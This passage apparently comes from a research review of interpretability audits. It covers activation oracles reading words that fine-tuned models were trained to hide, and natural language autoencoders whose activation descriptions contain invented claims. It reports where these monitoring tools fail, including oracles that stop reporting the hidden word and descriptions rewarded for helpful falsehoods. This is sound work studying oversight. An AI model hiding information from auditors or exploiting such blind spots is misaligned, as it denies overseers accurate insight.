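| Number written by the oracle | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Choice among the 20 possible words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

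Torrielli and colleagues prompted the oracles to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings were useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle output 100 almost every time. Agreement among repeated answers was much more informative and required no labelled examples.

Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers scored the 20 possible words directly instead of using the oracle's free-text answers. Most of the wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", and in a third to a half of these cases the oracle still gave the correct word the highest probability of the 20. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks it. But a fixed list of candidates makes the oracle more like a probe, and an auditor looking for an unknown secret would not have the list.

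### An oracle that stops reporting a word

One might expect an oracle to improve if researchers train it on activations from the very model they want to inspect. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy. For copies trained only on the hinting game, the results were as follows:

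| Oracle's training activations | Hidden word named correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% |

(These percentages are higher than those of Torrielli and colleagues partly because many of the activations came from replies containing hints.)

General damage to the oracle cannot explain this pattern. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Each oracle may have learned to ignore traces of its own hidden word because they were present throughout its training, whatever the correct answer was. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and all the oracles were less accurate at reading those models.

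The hidden word still seemed to be present inside the oracle, since a linear probe on one of its late layers identified the word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 also made it more likely to name the word, which suggests that the problem arises when the oracle turns the information into an answer. However, Bersia and Gaintseva note that their probes on the inspected models could have recognised which fine-tuned copy produced an activation, and the same may be true of the probe inside the oracle.

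### Invented details in natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders have a different problem, because their training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the result on the four autoencoders that Anthropic released. One language model divided each description into separate claims and compared them with the text that the target had read. Another saw only the description and had to answer questions about the text or pick its true continuation from ten options. The scores are percentages:

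| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

The descriptions are informative but mostly unsupported. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but contained several invented names, including "Kristopher Ellis". A wrong name can still help the reconstructor if it resembles the right one or signals the topic.

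When Lek and colleagues retrained natural language autoencoders on three models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. They also cite a study in which autoencoders that started from different kinds of descriptions reached similar reconstruction scores, although some descriptions were much more plausible than others. Good reconstruction therefore shows that the part that writes the description can pass information to the part that reconstructs the activation, but not that a person should take the description literally.

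A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. Li and colleagues wanted verbalisers to report what the text does not reveal, and Lek and colleagues' judge would count such a report as unsupported even if it correctly described the target's reasoning. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* avoids calling implausible descriptions false for a similar reason: nobody can rule out that the model was computing something unrelated to its text. A claim that contradicts the text, such as a wrong name, is more likely to be an error, but the percentages in the table combine these claims with ones that the text merely does not confirm.

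Lek and colleagues also found that the usual reward ignores some information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the remaining two still average to zero. The reconstructor's best guess therefore has the same expected squared error as before, and the verbaliser gets no reward for the information. Their alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noise makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) look equally likely, "horizontal" identifies the activation as (1, 0). On three models, this method kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. But the new reward still measures only how well a description predicts the activation, so it can reward a false detail that improves the prediction.
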